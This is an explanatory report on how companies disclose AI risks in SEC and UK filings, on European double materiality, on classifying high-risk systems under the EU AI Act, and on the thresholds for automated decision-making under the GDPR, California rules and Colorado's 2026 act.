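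Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no company that files with the SEC. The study had to leave out companies that don't file, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC registrant except Alphabet.

### More warnings, little detail

Companies are disclosing more. The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but eight companies account for 87% of the incidents whose risk type appeared in filings.

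The share of companies listing AI as a risk factor has also risen. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% in 2025. The 2024 figure was 58%, according to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), whose count includes robotics and automation. As of December 2025, the share was 83%, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. Smaller companies mention AI less often. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports by US public companies of all sizes and found AI among the risk factors in 4% for 2020 and 43% for 2024.

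A risk warning helps investors tell companies apart only if companies more exposed to the risk are more likely to give the warning. Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent for AI. *Whose Risks Count?* reviews earlier research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

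AI warnings seem to be following the same pattern, this time without a specific SEC rule. The researchers counted 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Companies apparently responded more to general news about AI than to their own experience.

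The warnings are also vaguely worded. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and found boilerplate in every group they sampled, though they didn't measure how much. Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, and about falling behind competitors. None mentioned job losses across society, environmental harm or the pollution of the information ecosystem. People classified the sentences by hand, so the absence of information ecosystem harms isn't just an artefact of using language models.

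Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, measured the vagueness in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. They extracted every passage containing an AI term, and a language model labelled each one as describing a risk, a use, a supplier or a past harm. The model then rated how substantive each risk passage was, on three levels:

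- **Boilerplate** could appear unchanged in almost any report.
- **Moderate** text names an area of risk, such as compliance with AI regulation, without explaining how harm would arise or what the company is doing about it.
- **Substantive** text gives a specific mechanism and concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date.

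The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were rated substantive. About a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk did so only in boilerplate. In most, the company named a real area of risk but said nothing more about it.

The 4.3% probably understates how many reports contain something useful. Each report gets the rating that most of its risk passages received, so one detailed paragraph among three vague ones doesn't change the rating. The model found 97% of the risk passages in a set of 474 passages that a person had labelled, and it was right about 82% of the passages it labelled as risks. The ratings of substance are less certain, and Jaworski and Sutton treat them as approximate.

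The reports hardly mention past harms. The model tagged passages about harm in seven reports, and when Jaworski and Sutton reread them, they found real incidents in four. They suggest several reasons why the reports are vague, including immature governance and the fear that specific statements would create liability. Better internal controls would help a company that doesn't know its risks, but a company that knows them and prefers to be vague will probably stay vague until a rule requires more detail.

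### Do harms come back to the company?

Supporters of financial materiality argue that harms to other people eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits and lost revenue. If so, a test written for investors will also catch harms to the public, and a second test would mostly add paperwork. Supporters of impact materiality answer that some harms have no claimant. A borrower refused by a biased loan model can complain or sue, but no individual can sue over a decline in public debate.

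Supporters of a financial threshold can point out that companies mostly disclose the risk of system failures, and that they now disclose the risk of discrimination and toxic content affecting groups. Companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of discrimination and toxic content incidents before 2024, but in only 3% since. However, disclosure of many AI risks rose together after ChatGPT appeared, so the change doesn't show that particular companies were bearing the costs of the harms they caused. Of 82 discrimination incidents whose risk type the company hadn't already disclosed, only one led to disclosure by the next filing. This isn't decisive either, because the next filing may be only weeks away and a lawsuit can take years.

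Social system harms have ten years of records, which allows more time to see whether harms return to companies as costs. The filings show little sign of this. Companies left out 99% of these harms before 2024 and 96% since. However, the study measured what companies disclosed rather than what incidents cost them, so it can't rule out that some harms were expensive and went undisclosed.

An identifiable victim doesn't guarantee disclosure. Companies' disclosures missed 42% of incidents of fraud and manipulation, such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims know who they are, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. The critics' argument therefore needs a slight correction, because disclosure seems to depend on whether someone can make the company pay.

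A company may disclose an AI risk to investors without mentioning the people who might be hurt. Companies disclosed the risk type for 383 incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. For 245 of these, the passages mentioned harm only to the company, such as fines or damage to its reputation.

One remedy is to make harm more expensive for the companies that cause it. The European Commission can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a 20% profit margin, the maximum fine would take 30% of a year's profit, which investors would notice. Compensation for two dozen warehouse workers doesn't grow with the size of the employer, so at a very large company it may never become material. Fines based on turnover avoid this problem, but only for conduct that the law already forbids, and only if companies expect the authorities to act.

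Another remedy is to require companies to report a particular fact in investor filings whether or not it matters financially. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in these filings. A similar rule for AI would need a list of facts to report, and harms from AI are much harder to define and count than mine injuries.

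### Double materiality in Europe

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) go further with a double materiality rule, which requires companies to report a matter if it is important either to their finances or to the people and environment they affect. A bank whose loan model wrongly refuses thousands of customers would have to consider the effect on them even if none of them sued.

The standards now cover far fewer companies. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains that EU companies have to report only if they exceed both €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees. According to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published*, the underlying directive also covers non-EU parent companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU and a subsidiary or branch there with turnover above €200 million, which probably includes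 the largest US technology groups. An EU recruitment agency with 900 employees does not have to report, even if its software ranks two million applicants a year.

The EU has also revised the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) confirms that the revised standards keep double materiality. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that they came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting in 2027, with early use allowed for 2026.

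The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) describes changes to the materiality assessment. Companies may work from the top down, which generally spares them from assessing each impact separately. They must leave out immaterial information, except in defined circumstances, whereas an earlier draft only allowed them to. They can also omit some information that would seriously harm them commercially. EFRAG, which drafted the standards, estimated that its version would cut reporting costs by about a third. However, a top-down review could easily miss a loan model or a ranking tool inside one department.

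None of the ten ESRS topics specifically addresses AI, so companies have no AI heading to prompt a closer look and can report its impacts only under topics such as workers or consumers. Companies also still judge for themselves which impacts are material. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence from two years of reporting that they judge harms to workers or consumers to be material more often than harms to affected communities. This resembles the pattern in US filings, where the most diffuse harms are the most likely to go unmentioned, so double materiality may narrow the gap without closing it. *Whose Risks Count?* proposes testing this by matching the same AI incidents to European sustainability reports. Companies that adopt the revised standards early will publish their first reports under them in 2027, and most of the others will follow in 2028.

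## Classifying a use under the EU AI Act

Whether the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends on what a system is for, not on how much money is at stake for the company. A recruitment agency too small to report under the European sustainability standards can still fall under the Act because of its ranking software. Classification follows this order:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Is the practice banned?
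3. Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment (Article 6(1))?
4. Is its intended purpose on the list in Annex III (Article 6(2))?
5. If it is on the list, does the Article 6(3) filter release it?
6. Do the transparency duties of Article 50 apply anyway?

A banned practice needs no further classification. Steps 3 and 4 are separate routes to high-risk status, and the filter applies only to systems on the Annex III list.

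Most of the practical detail comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects supervisors to use them as a benchmark. The consultation was due to end on 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the examples in the draft may still change.

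### AI systems and banned practices

Software counts as an AI system if it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission says that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. A hiring model that learned its weights from past hires is covered, but a spreadsheet that gives applicants two points per year of experience, using weights a manager typed in, probably isn't. Both might reject the same people, so this first step already produces some false exclusions, although discrimination law applies to both.

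The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

Of the Act's bans, the one on emotion recognition is the most likely to affect employers. It doesn't cover systems used for medical or safety reasons, which are high-risk instead. It also applies only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a typing rhythm, so the European Commission doesn't count software that infers an article's tone from its words. By the same reasoning, a tool that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from her written answers would fall outside the ban but still be high-risk, because it evaluates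 a candidate.

### Products and safety components

Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, an independent check against its legal requirements. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. The Act reuses a threshold that product regulators have already set, so there is no need to decide again which products are dangerous.

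The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does.

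Software that groups a lift's passengers to shorten their wait is meant for convenience, so it isn't a safety component unless a fault in it could move the lift with its doors open. The narrowing may therefore be smaller than it looks, because a provider still has to work out what happens when its software fails.

The European Union also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, so a factory robot's safety software should face similar demands under that regulation. Products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference that affects neither, no longer meet the condition in Article 6(1).

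### The list in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. It lists particular high-risk uses within each area, and the European Commission expects most systems in these areas to fall outside the list.

The wording of each entry matters. A model that scores a consumer's creditworthiness is on the list, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not, even if the company's owner backs the loan and the lender also checks the owner. The insurance entry covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering isn't doing law enforcement, because it is meeting its own legal obligation rather than acting for the police.

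The employment entry has one part for hiring and another for managing workers. The second part includes a materiality test, since it covers decisions about working conditions only if they are significant. Refusing leave counts as significant, but allocating office space doesn't. One high-risk example from the European Commission is a retailer's software that ranks workers by punctuality and customer ratings and gives the best shifts to the highest ranked. An app that tells couriers where demand will be high is not high-risk, provided they can ignore it without penalty, nobody records who did, and ignoring it doesn't affect their future work.

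### How to read the intended purpose

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider classifies the system on this basis before launch.

A provider could try to avoid such a test by describing its product vaguely. The European Commission therefore treats a product as including high-risk purposes if its provider presents it as suitable for general use and doesn't consistently exclude those purposes. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing contradicts it. For example, an office assistant sold "for every team", with a demonstration video of it picking the best of fifty CVs, counts as a recruitment tool even if its contract excludes that use.

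DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that rebutting it may be difficult because many providers advertise uses in human resources and public administration. The presumption could cause false inclusions, since most customers of an office assistant will only use it for email and minutes. But the provider can avoid this by clearly excluding the high-risk uses in all its materials. It will lose some sales to recruiters, which seems fair if it doesn't want the duties that come with selling to them.

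Human involvement doesn't change whether a purpose is on the list. The European Commission reasons that a recruiter who reviews a ranking doesn't alter what the ranking is for. Human oversight is also a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising it exempted a provider from the requirements. The drawback is that a ranking recruiters mostly ignore gets the same classification as one they follow exactly. A provider classifying its product before launch can't know how closely recruiters will follow it.

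### The Article 6(3) filter

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The rationale is that such a system typically doesn't materially influence the decision. The examples in this table come from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | A use that passes | A use that fails |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
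| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and putting forward a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
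| (d) A preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

Under condition (a), software may sort, reformat or remove duplicates from material, but it may not evaluate it. In a visa file, for example, it may sort documents into folders named "travel itinerary" and "identity documents", but not into one named "less useful", because an official might never open that folder.

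Condition (b) requires a person to have finished the work and reached a result. The software can then clarify or check that result, as long as it doesn't change the rights or economic position of the people affected.

Condition (c) leaves the most room for influence, since the output may lead someone to reverse a decision. If a tool detects that an official refused a kind of claim she usually accepts, it may flag and explain the discrepancy. A person must then review the case properly, considering the original evidence along with the flag.

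Condition (d) covers work done before the assessment starts, while a procedural task under (a) can also take place during it. Under (d), the software's output has to be general background. If the software evaluates the individual case, it is doing part of the assessment rather than preparing for it.

A system is exempt if it meets at least one of the conditions, with no separate test of harm, so an exempt system can still pose some risk and a harmless one can fail to qualify. The European Commission nevertheless wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, and in light of the general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. This is slightly at odds with having no separate test, but presumably a "procedural" tool that turns out to sway decisions never met the condition. Even a component that does meet a condition can lose its exemption as part of a larger system.

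The filter never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. Scoring a shipment's customs risk from its container number and route isn't necessarily profiling either. Condition (c) might allow a tool that checks recruiters' decisions against past patterns, but the tool loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that evaluation is profiling.

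An AI system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. This rule is enough to settle many recruitment cases, because software that uses a CV to judge how well an applicant would do the job is profiling her by evaluating her from her personal data.

### From job description to ranking

Suppose our employer uses AI throughout its hiring. Following the examples from the European Commission, the classification would look like this:

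| Stage | What the AI does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | Writes it from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt under (a) |
| Job description | Chooses the necessary qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Advertisement | Flags discriminatory wording, using terms that experts have defined | Not on the list |
| Advertisement | Uses people's characteristics and browsing to choose who sees the vacancy | High-risk |
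| Application | Sends a personalised acknowledgement | Exempt under (a) |
| Application | Organises CV information in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Checks | Confirms a lawyer's bar membership in the official register | Exempt under (a) |
| Checks | Combines work history, finances and online activity into a risk score | High-risk |
| Selection | Scores answers or ranks applicants | High-risk |
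| Interview | Finds a time and sends reminders | Exempt under (a) |
| Afterwards | Looks for bias in past decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt under (c) |

The two job descriptions might be identical, but the examples differ in who decided that the job needs a degree and ten years' experience, a decision that rules people out before anyone has applied. A recruiter who accepts the model's suggested qualifications with one click falls between the two examples, probably nearer the second.

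The searchable database is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The European Commission exempts it as a "clearly defined and limited function", but classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CVs and online profiles using criteria a recruiter has typed in and then produces a shortlist. Most search functions now sort results by relevance, which produces a ranking, and recruiters tend to open the results at the top. The exemption is much safer to rely on if results appear by date or in alphabetical order.

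The draft calls the database a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). The final version should correct this mismatch, because a provider has to specify the condition it relies on.

The classification also depends on who uses the tool. Software that compares a CV with a vacancy is high-risk when an employer uses it to assess candidates. If an applicant uses similar software to improve her own CV, and only she sees the suggestions, that use isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

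### Registering an exempt system

Before relying on the filter, a provider must write an assessment that covers the system's purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which of the filter's conditions it meets and why it doesn't involve profiling. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the system's entry in the EU database before they buy it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration but keeping the written assessment. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the political deal of May 2026 brought mandatory registration back. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal as a whole weakened key protections, while industry groups had wanted more simplification.

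The European Union then removed two items from the form, a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. Providers must still state the system's purpose and the condition they rely on. A researcher could therefore count how many recruitment tools providers claim are "preparatory", but couldn't check whether the claims make sense. Only authorities can demand the full reasoning, and they can also reclassify a system.

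A provider does not have to register a tool that falls outside Annex III. This gives the provider some reason to argue that its product was never on the list instead of claiming an exemption, which would leave a public record.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A provider has far more obligations than a deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on those obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, as the recruiters did with the office chat assistant.

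In that last case, whether the vendor or the employer is the provider depends on how the vendor described the assistant. If the vendor marketed it for any use, the European Commission's draft would already treat it as high-risk. The recruiters have then not changed its purpose, so the vendor keeps the provider's duties. If the vendor clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the employer has changed the purpose and takes on those duties.

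Under the second outcome, the original provider normally has to help the new one, and the 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the European Union kept the original Act's exception for vendors that clearly specified that nobody should turn their product into a high-risk system. If the exception applies, the employer would be responsible for the accuracy and documentation of a model it didn't build and can't inspect. In practice, it would probably have to stop using the assistant for ranking. Before allowing such a use, a company should read the vendor's sales material as well as the contract.

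The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how much informal use by staff amounts to a change of purpose.

### Transparency duties and standard editing

Article 50 imposes transparency duties on AI whether or not it is high-risk, so they can still apply to a system that the filter has taken out of the high-risk category. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when permitted emotion recognition is used on them. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial.

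The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The Commission published separate draft guidelines on Article 50 on 8 May, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

The marking duty includes a materiality threshold. It doesn't apply where the AI assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. This exempts the press office's spelling tool but not a model that writes the whole press release from three bullet points.

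For cases between these, the number of changed words is a poor guide. Replacing "sales may double" with "sales will double" changes one word but turns a possibility into a firm prediction, while a tool can rearrange half a paragraph without changing its meaning. The provider also has to decide which output to mark before seeing the individual edits. The practical solution is probably to classify by function, marking output from the "write a draft" button but not from the "correct spelling" button.

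A company that publishes text to inform people about matters of public interest has to disclose if AI generated or manipulated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Human involvement can remove this duty, but it can't take a recruitment tool off the Annex III list. The difference is defensible because an editor can read a whole press release, while a recruiter who looks at the top ten of 20,000 applications hasn't reviewed the rest.

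The marking exception depends on how much the AI changed the content, while classification under Article 6 depends on how the system affects people. A company has to apply both tests because they can lead to opposite results. The tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's specifications is exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3), but its provider still has to mark the text. A ranking tool that outputs only a list of scores is high-risk but generates no prose to mark.

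### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union blamed the postponement on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

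The new dates may matter less than the exception for existing systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this exception to types and models rather than individual copies, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exception also covers deployers, so our employer might not owe its applicants the oversight and notice otherwise required from December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

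For software that changes every few weeks, much will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Replacing the underlying language model would seem to qualify and a new colour scheme does not, but many updates in between will be disputed.

### Objections to a fixed list

Critics call the list too broad and too slow. They consider it too broad because it ignores scale. A clinic that uses ranking software to fill two vacancies a year has the same high-risk system as an agency that uses it on two million applicants, although the clinic's expected harm is far smaller. The filter doesn't correct this, because none of its conditions depends on the number of people affected. One defence of the list is that the provider classifies a product once for all its customers and can't easily know how many people each will rank.

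There is little good evidence on how many systems the list covers. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 company AI systems under the draft law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but couldn't classify the remaining 40%. The true share was therefore between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5–15%. These figures are of limited use now because they predate the four filter conditions and the draft guidelines, whose examples would settle some of the unclear cases. The guidelines don't include a newer estimate. The EU database should eventually provide better numbers for high-risk and exempt systems, but not for tools whose providers decided they weren't on the list.

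The list also leaves out some consequential uses. Software that helps private landlords choose tenants isn't on it, unless it evaluates creditworthiness or does something else the annex mentions. Most entries concern decisions about individuals, so the list also omits many of the diffuse harms that companies leave out of their investor filings. For example, no entry covers a search engine change that makes news outlets lose most of their readers.

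The European Commission can update the list without a new law. It must review the list every year and can add, amend or remove uses, or change the filter conditions, by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. But it can add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Tenant selection could perhaps fit under essential services. A use outside all eight areas would need new legislation, which doesn't always take long. The 2026 amendments, including the ban on AI-generated sexual images, went from proposal to publication in about eight months.

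## Judging how far a system influences a decision

The EU AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters mostly ignore the ranking. Laws on automated decision-making, by contrast, impose duties only when the software's output influences the decision enough, and how much is enough varies widely between these laws.

### Four tests, from narrowest to widest

| Law | Operative words | Decisions it covers |
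|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law | "based solely on automated processing" | Those that no person really takes |
| California's privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Those taken without a competent person's involvement |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026 and in effect from 1 January 2027 | "materially influence" | Those where the output is more than a trifle and affects the outcome |
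| Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect | "substantial factor" | Those that the output assists and could alter |

Colorado's 2024 act set a lower bar with "substantial" than the 2026 act does with "material", although "substantial" may sound stricter. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that under the 2024 act, AI only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. Under the newer wording, the output has to affect the outcome. If a manager glanced at a score and could have followed it, the score would have met the 2024 test, but under the 2026 act her employer can argue that it made no difference.

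Article 22 has the narrowest test and the heaviest consequences. It prohibits the decisions it covers unless an exception applies, while Colorado's new act mostly entitles people to information and a review of the decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the new act drops the old one's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. A wide threshold is easier to defend when the only duty is to give notice, because including a system by mistake then imposes little burden.

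### Credit scores and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in.

If read literally, "solely" would let two companies avoid the rule by splitting the work, with one calculating a score and the other issuing the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it explained its method only in outline, called the details a trade secret, and argued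 that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The judges worried that the loan applicant would otherwise have no protection against either company, because SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would deny making a decision and the bank couldn't explain a formula it had never seen.

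By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores job applicants may be making the decision if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. The Court didn't quantify "strongly", so the threshold remains unclear.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to allow solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made them. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the judgment would still matter. The UK replaced its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

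### California's definition of human involvement

In California, technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand how to read and apply the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision based on that analysis (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A clerk who approves whatever the software suggests doesn't meet this standard, so the system is still covered.

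California's test differs little from the European one. It adds a description of the reviewer's job that a company can check. Whether New York City's hiring law applies also depends on how far a tool assists or replaces human discretion.

California's regulations cover only businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's act has no such limit and includes nonprofits. California also requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. Employers don't have to offer either for a hiring tool if they use it solely to assess ability to do the job and it works without unlawful discrimination. Many vendors of ranking software will presumably claim that their products meet these conditions.

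### Colorado's definition, part by part

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to software that processes personal data and produces an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The bill can therefore cover a landlord's tenant-selection software, which mostly falls outside the EU's list.

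Software materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

- Its output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision. A de minimis factor is an input too slight to count.
- The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The act also explicitly excludes routine tools, including spell-checkers, calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. Our press office's spelling tool therefore needs no further analysis. A general chatbot is also excluded, provided nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids using its content in them.

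An exclusion that is harder to apply covers tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. If a language model writes two lines about each CV, "Six years in warehousing, forklift licence" is a summary, but "Solid experience but little ambition" is a judgement, and a recruiter who reads it may never open the file. A separate exclusion for summaries applies only if the system produces no score, ranking or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome, and the state's draft rules define "other inference" to include opinions and characterisations. A company that relies on these exclusions should therefore read a sample of the summaries, because the product description won't be enough to show whether the exclusions apply.

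If a covered tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has thirty days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company generally gets sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

### How slight is "de minimis"?

The statute's definition of material influence doesn't address the role of a human being, as Byte Back (2026) points out, but the attorney general may clarify it through rules. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings for comment:

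| | Low bar (Standard 1) | High bar (Standard 2) |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too slight to count if | Its impact is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It isn't "a substantial factor" |
| Where other factors mattered much more | The output can still count | The output may drop out |
| Evidence that helps the company | The reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it or decided against it, or another documented criterion settled the matter | A reviewer with expertise and authority independently analysed substantial other information, and the outcome fits that information |

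According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the low bar probably covers a recommendation that only slightly influences a hiring decision, even if a person gave other things more weight. The high bar brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which widened the law's reach in the 2024 act but narrows it here.

Both readings include a presumption of material influence. It applies to an output that limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a score, ranking or similar inference. The output must concern the individual and be consistent with the outcome. The decision-maker must have reviewed it, or someone must have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. If the presumption applies, the company has to show that the output didn't matter.

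A revised draft of 6 October adopted the high bar and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw (2026), who wrote the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft. A company can rebut the presumption with a consistently applied cut-off, an independent review of substantial information, or other evidence from the time of the decision.

The high bar's conditions closely resemble California's test of human involvement. CCIA, a technology trade group, had complained in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's statutory threshold was "significantly lower" than California's. If the October draft becomes final, much of that difference may disappear in practice, even though the legislature chose broader wording.

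The high bar also has a practical weakness. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 and then reads the file may sincerely believe that she formed her poor opinion of it independently. A judgement recorded before the score appears is much better evidence of independence, but the August version of the high bar doesn't require one.

### Objections from both sides

The Chamber supports the high bar but wants the state to drop the "consistent with the outcome" condition. Crenshaw argues that this condition confuses correlation with causation, because it triggers the presumption even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool.

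Agreement between a tool and a recruiter is, on its own, weak evidence that the tool influenced her. If each independently rejects 80% of applicants, they will still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a presumption of influence only determines who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the recruiter formed her view before opening the score, whereas the employer can easily record this. The presumption seems reasonable as long as that record is enough to rebut it.

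SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association, asks for a rule that "automated out-sorting for human review" isn't material influence. Whether such sorting is harmless depends on which applicants get the human review. If a lender's software approves the easy applications and sends the doubtful ones to a person, nobody is denied a loan without human review. But if software sends the best hundred job applications to a recruiter and rejects the rest, no person reviews the rejected applications.

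Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay warned that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. The high bar gives some grounds for this concern, because the company writes the record of its own reviewer's expertise and independence, and the state will see that record only if it investigates.

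Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the 26 October hearing objected to the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, but no final rules seem to have appeared by early December. The attorney general's office has said it will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise the Chamber considers too vague to plan around.

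The AI developer xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and enforcement was suspended as of early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The suit challenges a law that the legislature has since replaced, so its effect on the new act is unclear. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the compliance deadline, which is the safer assumption.

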